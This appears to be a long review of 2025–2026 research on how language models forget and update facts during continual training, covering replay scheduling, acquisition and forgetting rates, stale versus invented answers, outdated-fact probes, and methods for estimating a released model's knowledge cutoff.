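The replay methods in TiC-LM fix the mixture in advance and pick old pages at random. Research from 2026 tries to choose pages according to what a model is forgetting.

Atreya and colleagues borrowed their method from flashcard programs, which show a card again after a longer interval each time the learner gets it right. Their training program converts a model's perplexity on a page into a grade from 0 to 5. A grade below 3 makes the page due again at the next training step. A page returns one step after its first success and six steps after its second. After that, the interval is multiplied each time by a factor that starts at 2.5 and depends on the grades. Old pages that are due fill 20% of each batch, and new pages are scheduled the same way.

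The test used two small models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B, with 500 multiple-choice questions about older Wikipedia text and 500 about newer text. The table shows accuracy on the questions about older text.

| Update | TinyLlama | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| 20% replay, random pages | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| 20% replay, scheduled pages | 49.0% | 51.6% |

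This tests change over time, since the old and new Wikipedia texts are dated snapshots of the same articles. But it involves only one update, and in TiC-LM the serious forgetting came after many updates.

The TinyLlama results are also questionable. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a score of 11.7% can't be due to lost facts alone. The update may have damaged the model's ability to answer in the required form. In a separate comparison of replay shares, accuracy on old text was 49.6% with 20% old pages, but 23.4% with 35% and 27.4% with 95%. More training on old text should not halve a model's knowledge of it, so chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation. The 5-point advantage on Llama is more believable, though the choice of questions alone gives each of those scores a standard deviation of about 2 points.

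Atreya and colleagues included a control that replayed the pages with the highest perplexity. On TinyLlama, it did better than the schedule on new text (38.8% against about 20%) and much worse on old text (27.4% against 49.0%). They think this control neglects pages of middling difficulty, which a model can also forget.

A page can have high perplexity because it is full of unusual names, even if the model has forgotten nothing about it. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures loss against a baseline. For each old page, it subtracts the original model's log-perplexity from the current model's, which gives the change since learning for that page. For each new page, it instead subtracts the log-perplexity of a specialist model already trained on the new material, to estimate how much the current model still has to learn. At every step, the program scores equal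 numbers of old and new pages and trains on the highest-scoring half, whichever group they come from.

At first the model has forgotten nothing, so old pages score zero and new ones fill the batches. As it learns the new material and starts to forget, the share of old pages rises, reaching 19–32% near the end of training. Forgetting is measured as the increase in log-perplexity on general text. When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, the method cut forgetting to .071, from .125 with 10% random replay, at the same level of adaptation. A fixed share chosen after trying several can do about as well. When a 9-billion-parameter model learned German, 32% random replay led to less forgetting than the method did (.019 against .028), but the model learned slightly less German. The method's main benefit is that developers don't have to search for the right share, although they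 first have to train the specialist model.

*FOREVER* (2026), a general framework for continual learning, times replay by how much the model's parameters have changed. Parameter change takes less computation to track, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't directly reflect how much worse the model has become at any task.

Thede and colleagues tested adaptation to a new subject and a new language, but not to later dates. After an update on newer text, a model should give "Carney" a lower probability as the name of the Governor in an undated sentence from 2014. The scoring rule would count this drop as forgetting and might select the page for replay, pushing the model back towards an outdated answer. Their tests could not reveal this problem because learning German grammar doesn't make any English sentence out of date.

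### When the old text is unavailable

Replay requires old training text, which outsiders usually can't get for a released model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used text generated by the model instead. They sampled this text before an update, then penalized the model during the update for changing its predictions on those samples. In their tests, this nearly eliminated forgetting and worked about as well as using real pretraining text.

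The penalty closely resembles LwF, which gave no benefit in TiC-LM. The important difference is probably the text used to compare outputs. LwF normally uses the new training text, so it does little to protect predictions about anything that text doesn't mention, whereas Marek and colleagues use samples of what the model already knew.

They also found that replay cannot prevent forgetting when a model has too little spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A similar model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without that loss. The longer runs in TiC-LM used about 150 tokens per parameter, but developers of small released models sometimes use tens of thousands, so these models may forget more than the TiC-LM results suggest.

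These experiments again change the subject or language, from English to Spanish, from web text to mathematics, and from general text to a hardware design language. Self-generated text would also repeat what the model had learned by the time of sampling, including names that the update is supposed to replace.

### The order in which facts arrive

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested change over time with invented facts so that they could control what each model was given and when. They wrote yearly records from 2000 to 2024 for 25,000 fictional people, with details such as birthday, university and employer. They gave some models each person's records in date order and gave others the same records shuffled. The models had between 110 and 682 million parameters.

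Models trained in date order performed well on the most recent years and poorly on earlier ones, even when every record stated its year. Zhao and Zhu's explanation is that a person's employer rarely changes over a short stretch of date-ordered text, so a model can predict it from the name alone and gains almost nothing by using the year. Shuffled text mixes a person's old and new employers, so the model needs the year to predict the right one.

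By the same reasoning, training a model only on 2014 text does not encourage it to connect Carney with 2014 in particular, and when Bailey appears in later text, replacing the name is enough to predict the new text. Replay would put both names in the same update. Besides refreshing old facts, this would encourage the model to learn when each name was right, provided that the pages contain some clue to their date. Li and colleagues did not add dates to their training pages but suggest trying it.

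Models trained in date order were also quicker to update. To change a fact or add a new one, Zhao and Zhu trained each model on it until the model gave the new value a higher probability than the value it had previously ranked highest. Models trained in date order needed 27–58% fewer steps than those trained on shuffled records, mainly because they responded more strongly to each example. One pair of 110-million-parameter models started with almost the same gap between the old and new values, but the first training signal was twice as large in the model trained in date order. That model needed 53 steps, compared with 73 for the other.

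Zhao and Zhu kept most of both benefits by shuffling the records up to 2020 and leaving those from 2021 to 2024 in order. The model trained this way answered questions about both periods well and needed 16–44% fewer steps to learn a change than one trained on fully shuffled records. They then briefly trained Gemma 2 9B, a released Google model, on records arranged in the same way. Its accuracy on the current facts in their test rose from 42% to 98%, and it then learned a correction in fewer steps than either the original model or one trained on the same records in shuffled order.

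Half replay is similar in structure, since the months arrive in order and each new one is mixed with a random sample of older months. But the fictional records are much tidier than a web crawl, where many pages are undated and a new dump may still contain pages that list a person's old employer as the current one.

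## Following single facts through an update

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy before and after an update cannot show how many correct answers a model lost, because new correct answers may offset the losses. For example, a model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after an update may have kept the same 600 correct answers, or it may have lost 150 and gained 150 others.

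To find out, researchers ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Acquisition is the share of questions that the model got wrong before the update and right after it. Forgetting is the share that it got right before and wrong after. The difference between them is the change in accuracy:

change in accuracy = acquisition − forgetting

Both are usually shares of all questions, which can make losses look small. If the model in the example lost 150 of its 600 correct answers, forgetting would be 15% of the 1,000 questions, but the model would have lost 25% of the answers it had right.

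### Small net changes, many changed answers

Öncel and colleagues measured both rates for six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one further on web pages collected after its cutoff, which was August 2024 for Gemma 3 1B and December 2023 for the others. The main runs used 6 billion tokens. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, the set of questions generated from daily news. Five of the six models improved on questions about events before their cutoffs, and five improved on questions about later events. The average gain in F1 was 0.027 on the earlier events and 0.043 on the later ones.

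The table shows what happened to the true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, as percentages of all those questions. The last column, explained below, is an estimate of how many answers would change in each direction through guessing.

| Model | Acquisition | Forgetting | Change in accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 | 14 |
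| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 | 17 |

OLMo2-7B improved the most, but it still got 9.3% of all questions wrong that it had previously got right, or about 15% of its earlier correct answers. Its figures should be treated with caution because the changed answers imply that accuracy rose by 16.7 points, but elsewhere in the paper it rises only from 62% to 69%.

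Models that gained more answers also tended to lose more. Across 191 pairs of rates, from different models, learning rates and training methods, Öncel and colleagues found this relationship:

forgetting ≈ 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

On this line, an update that corrects 20% of the answers turns 14.5% from right to wrong, and an update that corrects less than 6.25% turns more answers wrong than it corrects. Accuracy rose in 82% of the cases. Higher learning rates led to more changes in both directions, and at the highest learning rates Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B lost more right answers than they gained.

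The researchers think this happens because models store facts in overlapping patterns, so changing parameters to add one fact disturbs others. That may be true, but guessing could produce a similar relationship. If an update only makes a model guess again on true-or-false questions it knows nothing about, about a quarter of those answers will go from wrong to right and about a quarter from right to wrong. An update that disturbs more guesses therefore raises both rates, even if the model hasn't learned or lost any facts.

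### Lost knowledge or changed guesses

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a way to subtract the changes expected from guessing. It assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know an answer, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. On a true-or-false test, random guesses are right as often as they are wrong. If a model gets 26% of the questions wrong, it has therefore probably guessed another 26% correctly. If it again gets 26% wrong after the update, about 0.26 × 0.26, or 7%, of the answers should go from a lucky guess to an error. The same share should go the other way. With k options, the general formula is

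expected changes in each direction = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

The last column of the table gives the results of this formula for the six models. Forgetting is lower than guessing alone would produce in four of them and less than 2 points higher in the other two, so the correction leaves almost no evidence of lost knowledge. For OLMo2-7B, acquisition is still about 18 points above what guessing would produce, or 14 points if the lower figure for its final accuracy is right.

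But the correction probably subtracts too much. Llama 3.2 1B changed far fewer answers than independent guesses would have, so it must often have repeated its earlier guess. Some of the losses that the formula attributes to chance could therefore be real, and true-or-false questions can't show whether they are. The multiple-choice questions have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time.

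A model's score can also rise because its answering habits change. On the true-or-false questions about earlier events, Gemma 3 1B's F1 rose by 0.10. Its accuracy rose by less, though the paper gives two figures, 7.7 points from the changed answers and 4 points in a separate table. F1 here is the average of the scores for "yes" and "no", so strongly favouring one answer lowers it. Some of the F1 gain, and more than half if the 4-point figure is right, therefore seems to come from more balanced answers.

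Another test by Öncel and colleagues suggests that much of the improvement doesn't depend on learning particular facts. On questions they wrote from pages newer than all the training text, five of the six models still improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The researchers attribute this to more current knowledge and reasoning, which could help a model forecast events. Practice with recent text may also make models better at answering this kind of question.

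The gain on events before the cutoff was no larger, at 0.027, so a general improvement in answering could explain all of it without the re-crawled pages that the researchers credit.

A better test would record the probability the model assigns to the right answer before and after the update. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the model's answer with little loss of knowledge, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 is hard to explain as a new guess. Questions that ask for a name would also help, because a model is unlikely to guess the right one.

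### Why TiC-LM found more forgetting

The net losses were small, whereas in TiC-LM plain monthly updating raised models' perplexity on web text they had learned earlier by about 10%. Öncel and colleagues suggest that re-crawled pages in their new dumps limited the losses by acting as a kind of replay, but TiC-LM's dumps also contained such pages.

The number of updates, one against 113, is a more likely reason. Öncel and colleagues also updated Llama 3.2 3B three times, each time with half a year of newer text. Its F1 on questions from 2020 to 2023 was 0.536 before the updates and 0.552, 0.550 and 0.535 after each one in turn. A single update on all the text gave 0.538. Forgetting did not build up over the three rounds, but three is probably too few to detect the problem, since TiC-LM's models hardly forgot anything in their first ten.

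The studies also differed in how much new text they used. OLMo2-7B had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before its update, and the 6 billion new ones added 0.15%. In TiC-LM, the updates together used as many tokens as the initial training, or three times as many in the longer runs. A model can't learn much from a small update, but most of its parameters also stay close to their earlier values. Öncel and colleagues trained OLMo2-7B with a peak learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the best rate for new text in TiC-LM.

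The two studies also measured different things. Perplexity on whole pages reflects even small changes in a model's predictions that don't change its answers, so a model could get noticeably worse at predicting pages from 2014 and still answer nearly all the same questions about that year.

How much the models had already been trained may matter too. The gain after the cutoff was largest for OLMo2-7B, which had about 555 training tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.2 1B, with about 7,260, got slightly worse. This fits the finding by Marek and colleagues that heavily trained small models have little spare capacity. But Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit this pattern, and with only six models the correlation could easily be due to chance.

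### Stale answers and invented ones

Counting right and wrong answers is not enough when the facts have changed. Two models may both give the wrong name for the current Governor of the Bank of England, but one that names the previous governor has learned something about the office, while one that names somebody who never held it may know nothing.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, separated these errors with 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. For each post, they took a dated list of holders from Wikidata and checked where the model's answer appeared on it. They sorted the answers into five main groups, shown here with examples from Llama 2, whose cutoff they put at September 2022.

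| Question | Model's answer | Right answer | Did the right answer take over after the cutoff? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chaired the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | No | Correct |
| Who owned Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | No | Earlier holder |
| Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Yes | Holder who left before the cutoff |
| Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Yes | Holder at the cutoff |
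| Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Yes | Name not on the list |

"Toshiba", "Tuchel" and "Wolf" are all stale answers, since each was once true. Only "Wolf" would be expected from a model that knew everything up to its cutoff. Tuchel had already left Paris when Llama 2's training text ended, so the model's answer was out of date even relative to that text. Elbadry and colleagues use the term "stale recall" only for answers like "Tuchel".

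They call the last group "confabulation", or invented answers, though the names often belong to real people, and a real former holder missing from Wikidata could be counted in this group. When the right answer was someone who took over after the cutoff, all six models gave more invented answers than stale ones. The counts were 864 against 355 for Llama 2 and 135 against 127 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B also had the most correct answers, so stale answers may make up a larger share of errors in more accurate models. All six models are small by current standards, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

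Most errors were unrelated to changes after the cutoff. Between 46% and 76% of each model's answers were other wrong names for questions whose right answer predated the cutoff. Low accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because a small model may never have learned who coached NK Lokomotiva in any year.

When an update corrects a stale answer, the model may lose a name that was right for an earlier year. Correcting an invented answer doesn't carry this risk, because the invented name was never right.

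### Detecting outdated facts inside a model

Elbadry and colleagues also tried to detect outdated facts from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to recognize questions whose right answer had changed since the cutoff. They scored it with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen outdated fact a higher score than a randomly chosen current one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

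Their initial probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, but the year in the question partly revealed the answer. A model with a 2022 cutoff can only be out of date on questions about later years, so a probe could score well by separating questions about 2014 from questions about 2025. The researchers then retrained and retested the probes using only questions about years after the cutoff, and AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. No fact appeared in both the training and test questions.

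The control removes the easiest shortcut, but others may remain. A post is more likely to have a new holder four years after the cutoff than one year after it, and teams probably change coaches more often than companies change owners. The probe may partly be estimating, from such patterns, how likely a fact is to have changed. That would still be useful, and it is easier to explain than a model containing evidence of events after its training text.

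In another test, the researchers gave the same question to pairs of models with cutoffs on either side of a change. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases, so the wording of the question can't be the only cause. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff, so dates could have influenced this result as well.

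Existing methods based on a model's uncertainty did little better than chance at finding outdated facts, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. This is probably partly because the models also got many of the current facts wrong. On average, the models were less certain when they gave stale answers than when they were right, and least certain when they invented a name, but the differences were too small to be reliable. A threshold on uncertainty missed 55% of stale answers of the "Tuchel" kind, while a separate probe distinguished such answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

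The models seem to make little use of whatever the main probe detects. When the researchers removed a related pattern from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed.

### Superseded medical advice

A model can also fail on an old fact because it prefers the new one. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built TempoMed-Bench from clinical guidelines that the issuing organizations later revised. For example, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline requires doctors to confirm an obesity diagnosis with a measure besides body mass index, such as waist circumference. One language model checked that each change was substantial, and another then compared the versions and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences.

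Every question describes a patient and names the guideline and its year. The options are the new advice, the old advice, two other plausible treatments or tests, and "I don't know". The researchers then changed the year to that of the older guideline, which made the old advice the right answer. Accuracy on these questions was 25–54% of that on the questions about current guidance. In one comparison, GPT-5 got 79.7% right for the new guidelines and 37.7% for the old ones.

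Guan and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten the old advice during training, but they could not observe forgetting because they tested no earlier versions of the same models. A model may instead never have learned the old guideline, especially if few pages discuss it. It may also know both recommendations and choose the new one because developers train models to give safe, current medical advice. This mistake is particularly easy to make because the question about the old guideline includes the new recommendation as a wrong option.

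To test whether models could identify when the advice changed, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with each version for every year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would switch from the old advice to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the three smaller models never did. In most cases, GPT-5's answers followed no recognizable pattern over the years. This ideal is somewhat too strict because it requires agreement with the old advice even for years before the old guideline existed. But in 22% of cases, GPT-4.1 supported the new advice and rejected the old for every year, which looks like a preference for current guidance regardless of the date.

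The better of two search systems raised GPT-5's accuracy on old guidelines to only 51.9%, so lack of access to the text is probably not the whole problem. In one case the researchers examined, the model retrieved the right guideline but still answered incorrectly, which they attribute to other documents it had retrieved.

### What one correction costs

Zhao and Zhu, who found that models trained on records in date order are quicker to correct, followed replaced facts through an update. Their training data for Gemma 2 9B included 5,324 real facts that changed between 2001 and 2023. One was the coach of Tottenham Hotspur, who was Pochettino until 2019, Mourinho in 2020, and then Conte. The data included questions that gave no year and required the latest answer, as well as questions about particular years to preserve the history.

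On questions about past years, accuracy rose from 40% to 99% for facts in the training data. But for similar changing facts that the researchers had left out, the model got wrong about 25% of the past-year questions it had originally answered correctly. Accuracy on a separate set of general facts stayed at 89%, so the damage was concentrated on facts of the same kind as those in the update, and a general knowledge test would have missed it. The training may have taught the model to favour recent names whenever a question is about a coach or head of government.

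The researchers also derived a formula for how many training steps a single correction takes:

steps ≈ D / (η × A × G)

D is the gap to close, the logarithm of the old answer's probability minus the logarithm of the new answer's. If a model gives the old answer, "Carney", a probability of 0.9 and the new answer, "Bailey", 0.009, D is 4.6. If it gives "Bailey" 0.0009 instead, D is 6.9, so making the new answer ten times less likely adds only 50% to the number of steps. G measures how strongly the new answer's probability responds to small changes in the parameters, summed over all the parameters being trained. η is the learning rate, and A is a constant, 1.27, that the researchers fitted to some of their results.

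The formula follows from the first step of Adam, a common training algorithm. That step moves each parameter by about the learning rate, regardless of the strength of the parameter's signal, so it closes the gap by roughly η × G. Later steps close the gap faster on average, and A corrects for this. Across models of different sizes and training orders, predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91.

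The prediction is less exact for individual pairs of models. In one pair of 110-million-parameter models with almost the same gap, training in date order doubled G. That should have halved the number of steps, but they fell only from 73 to 53. This may be partly because shuffled models speed up more during an update, while the formula uses the same A for both.

Updates also did less damage in models trained on shuffled older records and date-ordered recent ones, changing 5–57% fewer answers about other people than in fully shuffled models. Zhao and Zhu saw a similar benefit with programs that edit facts directly in a model's parameters. In the partly ordered model, four such programs changed only 0.8–2.1% of the answers about other people. But three of them changed about 15% of the answers about the past of the person whose facts they were editing, and the fourth, an early method called ROME,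 changed 82%. If the same happened with real people, updating a model to make Bailey the current Governor would be more likely to damage what it knows about the Bank of England in 2014 than what it knows about other central banks.

### Whether lost knowledge comes back quickly

A model that answers wrongly after an update may still have most of the old knowledge in its parameters. If so, a little retraining should restore that knowledge much faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

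*Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with image classifiers. The researchers trained small networks on up to 20 tasks in a row, such as telling five kinds of object apart. Without replay or any other protection against forgetting, accuracy on earlier tasks often fell close to guessing. When the researchers briefly retrained the network on five examples of an old task, accuracy recovered to nearly its earlier level. Five examples can also teach a network something new, but accuracy rose far less on tasks the network had never learned.

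Some apparent forgetting in language models could be easy to reverse. In the replay study by Atreya and colleagues, TinyLlama scored 11.7% on four-option questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A few examples of the question format might have raised its score considerably.

Single facts need a stricter test. Five pictures of dogs can help a network recognize other dogs, but retraining a language model on the sentence "Carney was Governor in 2014" just gives it the answer again. A researcher could retrain the updated model on a few *other* facts from 2014 and check whether it again answers "Carney". The researcher would also have to give the same examples to a second model that had never trained on text from 2014, to show how much of the improvement came from new learning or better guessing.

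## Finding where a released model's knowledge ends

Researchers who train their own models know each one's training date, but they have to infer where a released model's knowledge ends from its test scores. They test the model on text from many periods, which fills in a single row of the matrix, and look for the point where the scores fall. That point is an estimate of the model's effective cutoff.

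The date a model's knowledge ends matters to anyone who tests the model on past events. An investor might check a trading strategy by having a model predict 2025 share prices, but a model that read about those prices in training may remember them. Zhang and Stadie showed that scores alone cannot rule out such recall, so the investor needs a reliable cutoff date.

### What developers declare

Anthropic publishes two dates for most of its models. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the "training data cutoff" is when the training data as a whole ends. For Claude Sonnet 4, *The next generation of Claude Models* lists these as January 2025 and March 2025. The two dates can be much further apart, as on the *Claude Haiku 4.5* page, which lists February 2025 and July 2025. Anthropic's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's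 training data?*, gives only July 2025 for the same model.

OpenAI gives a single cutoff date for GPT-6 Astra, 30 April 2026. But according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's crawler collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and some other data is from as late as 6 August 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* explains. Many of these summaries are missing, including the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

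Even a list of declared cutoff dates is hard to compile. In *How stale is your AI?*, Jozefiak found published cutoffs for only 10 of 20 current models in September 2026. He lists none for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the FinCutBench team (Li and colleagues) found a cutoff of March 2026 in Google's model card. According to the card, the model's knowledge of some subjects goes only to January 2025.

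### The version of an article that a model predicts best

In 2024, *Dated Data* introduced a way to date a model's knowledge from perplexity. The Johns Hopkins University researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

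Comparing how well a model predicts dated versions of the same article could show where its knowledge ends. For example, a 2018 version of an article about the Bank of England names Carney as Governor, while a 2021 version names Bailey. A model that trained mostly on the older version should predict that version better.

The method worked well on three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on article versions from that month. A model trained on RedPajama had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. Both results come from the same articles, so differences in difficulty between months can't explain them.

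The likely cause is that the crawled pages contain old copies of Wikipedia articles, which outnumber the copies in the snapshot. If a training set has nine old copies of an article that name Carney and one new copy that names Bailey, the model will probably predict the old version better.

Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss many. *Dated Data* found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty in Falcon's training data that differed only in their reference numbers. Another dataset, C4, had two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differed only in spaces and line breaks. RedPajama's crawled pages included ten identical copies of a text about Adam Sandler. Each remaining copy gives that version of the text more weight in training.

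Successfully removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile's developers deliberately included the Wikipedia snapshot three times. Models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff and no sharp minimum in March 2020, because the snapshot no longer outweighed the old copies from the web.

The result is a date for one source, and it shows which version of that source dominates the training data, not the latest fact the model can recall. The RedPajama model had trained on a 2023 version of Wikipedia, so it may have been able to answer some questions about 2022. News articles don't have monthly versions, so for these the researchers looked for the point where perplexity starts to rise. For the models trained on the Pile, perplexity on *The New York Times* articles started to rise in early 2020, around the date of the Pile's last crawl.

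The method also needs the probability a model assigns to each token in a text. Developers of closed models generally don't provide these probabilities, so outsiders have to ask the models questions instead.

### Sudden drops in answers about the news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven for each week of news. They grouped about 80,000 news items by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions, and the researchers picked the final set by hand. They kept, for example, a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected one from April 2022 about who won the 2021 Grand National, because the result was already a year old.

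Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. To find the drops, the researchers put each model's scores in date order and ran a change-point program called PELT, which divides a series into segments and gives each segment its own average. The usual version adds up the squared differences between the scores and their segment averages, plus a penalty for each change of segment.

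For example, the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have an average of 1, and their squared differences from it add up to 6. Splitting the series in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25 and lowers the total to 1.5. The program makes the split if the penalty is less than this drop of 4.5. A higher penalty gives fewer changes.

For xAI's Grok-4, the program found two changes close together, on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. The average score was 1.67 before the first change, and refusals rose from 6.5% before it to 77.0% after the second. The two changes look like a single boundary, which fits xAI's declared cutoff, reported by Pęzik and colleagues as November 2024. Asking Grok-4 for its cutoff would have given a date about a year too early.

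Claude Sonnet 4 had two changes almost two years apart, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had one. The last column of the table is the average score on the questions the models answered, calculated by assuming that every refusal scored 0.

| Model | Period of the events | Average score | Refusals | Average when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | To February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
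| | February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| | After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | To September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| | After September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

Claude Sonnet 4's second drop comes just before its reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The researchers suggest that the first drop may come from separate phases of training, such as initial training up to early 2023 followed by selective updates.

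In LLMLagBench, 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, show a change in scores between 12 and 26 February 2023. It is very unlikely that all nine developers ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder after that date, or something may have changed in the web text that all the developers use. LLMLagBench has no reference model that would distinguish between these explanations. Grok-4's scores stayed high through late 2024, so the later questions were answerable, but slightly harder questions might barely affect a model that strong.

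PELT also fits flat segments separated by sudden changes, so if a model's scores decline slowly over two years, it will turn the slope into steps. The first drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore be part of a gradual decline, in which case its date depends partly on where PELT placed the step.

A few high-scoring answers about events after a model's cutoff are weak evidence that it knows about those events. PLLuM, a further-trained Mistral model, got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues attribute these scores to guessing and scoring errors. For example, the answer "George Foreman is still alive" could get a high score on a question about the date of his death.

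### Missing knowledge or refusals

LLMLagBench instructed models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. A model's score falls whether it gives that response because it lacks the fact or because its developer taught it to decline questions about recent dates, even though it trained on text about them.

Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023 comes entirely from extra refusals, since its average on the questions it answered stayed at 1.75. The refusals could still reflect missing knowledge, because a model that refuses questions it can't answer would remain just as accurate on the rest. But a model that refuses more questions about later dates even when it could answer them would produce the same numbers.

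Refusals matter less for GPT-OSS-120B, whose average on answered questions fell from 0.77 to 0.28. This model probably knew much less about events after September 2023 than about earlier ones. Pęzik and colleagues give its declared cutoff as July 2024, ten months later. Its training data may have run until then but contained little news from the last months.

When a model can decline to answer, its score may greatly understate what it knows. FinCutBench gave models the same four-option questions about January to September 2026 with and without an "I don't know" option. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose an answer. When it could decline, it answered only 3.6% of the questions and got 98.4% of those right, so its overall score was 3.5%.

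Some of the correct answers behind Astra's 53.8% accuracy must have been lucky guesses. If Astra knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be k + 0.25 × (1 − k), which makes k about 38%. Seeing the options may also have helped it recognize answers it couldn't have produced unaided. Even so, a test that counts refusals as failures would have missed most of what the model could use, and might have put the model's knowledge boundary months too early.

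### A decline test and a fitted slope

FinCutBench therefore bases its dates on forced answers. Its 9,000 questions cover the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Each month has 50 questions on each of four subjects: the economy and policy, industries and supply chains, market-wide prices, and individual stocks and funds. Half of the questions are in Chinese and about the Chinese market, and the rest are in English and about the US market. Each model answers every question three times.

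The analysis begins with the month of a model's release and the 12 months before it. A program first checks whether accuracy fell at all. It tries every way of dividing these months into an earlier and a later part, with at least two months in each. To pass, the earlier part must be significantly better than both the later part and the 25% expected from guessing. For the difference between the two parts, the program uses

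p = exp(−2d² / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

where d is the fall in accuracy and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of questions in the two parts. If accuracy hadn't really fallen, the probability of seeing a fall this large would be at most p.

The 13 months can be split into an earlier and a later part in ten ways, and testing them all raises the risk of a false alarm. In the first window, the smallest p therefore has to be 0.0025 or less. When six months (1,200 questions) are compared with seven (1,400), accuracy has to fall by about 7 percentage points to meet this threshold. By a similar calculation, accuracy in the earlier part has to be at least 30%. If the test finds no decline, the program adds six earlier months and tries again with a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole search at no more than 5% per model.

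After detecting a decline, the program fits a curve with a high level, a straight slope and a low level. If S is the last month at the high level and B the first at the low level, accuracy in a month t between them is

accuracy(t) = low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

If accuracy falls from a high level of 70% at month S to a low level of 30% at month B, eight months later, it drops by 5 points a month. The program tries every possible pair of months for S and B and keeps the curve with the smallest total squared error. It then repeats the fit, requiring the low level to last at least three months instead of two, and accepts B as the model's boundary only if neither S nor B moves by more than one month.

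The researchers repeat the whole analysis 1,000 times to see how much the date depends on the choice of questions. Each time, they draw 50 questions at random, with replacement, from the 50 on each subject in each month, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. They report how often the program finds a boundary and the range that contains the middle 90% of the dates.

Four older Qwen2.5 models, all released before the months in this comparison, answer the same questions as a control. If the later questions were harder to guess, these models should do worse on them too. Between the first four and last four months of the window, accuracy fell by 50.2 points for GPT-6 Astra, 10.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.9 for the controls. Harder questions may therefore account for more than a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's decline.

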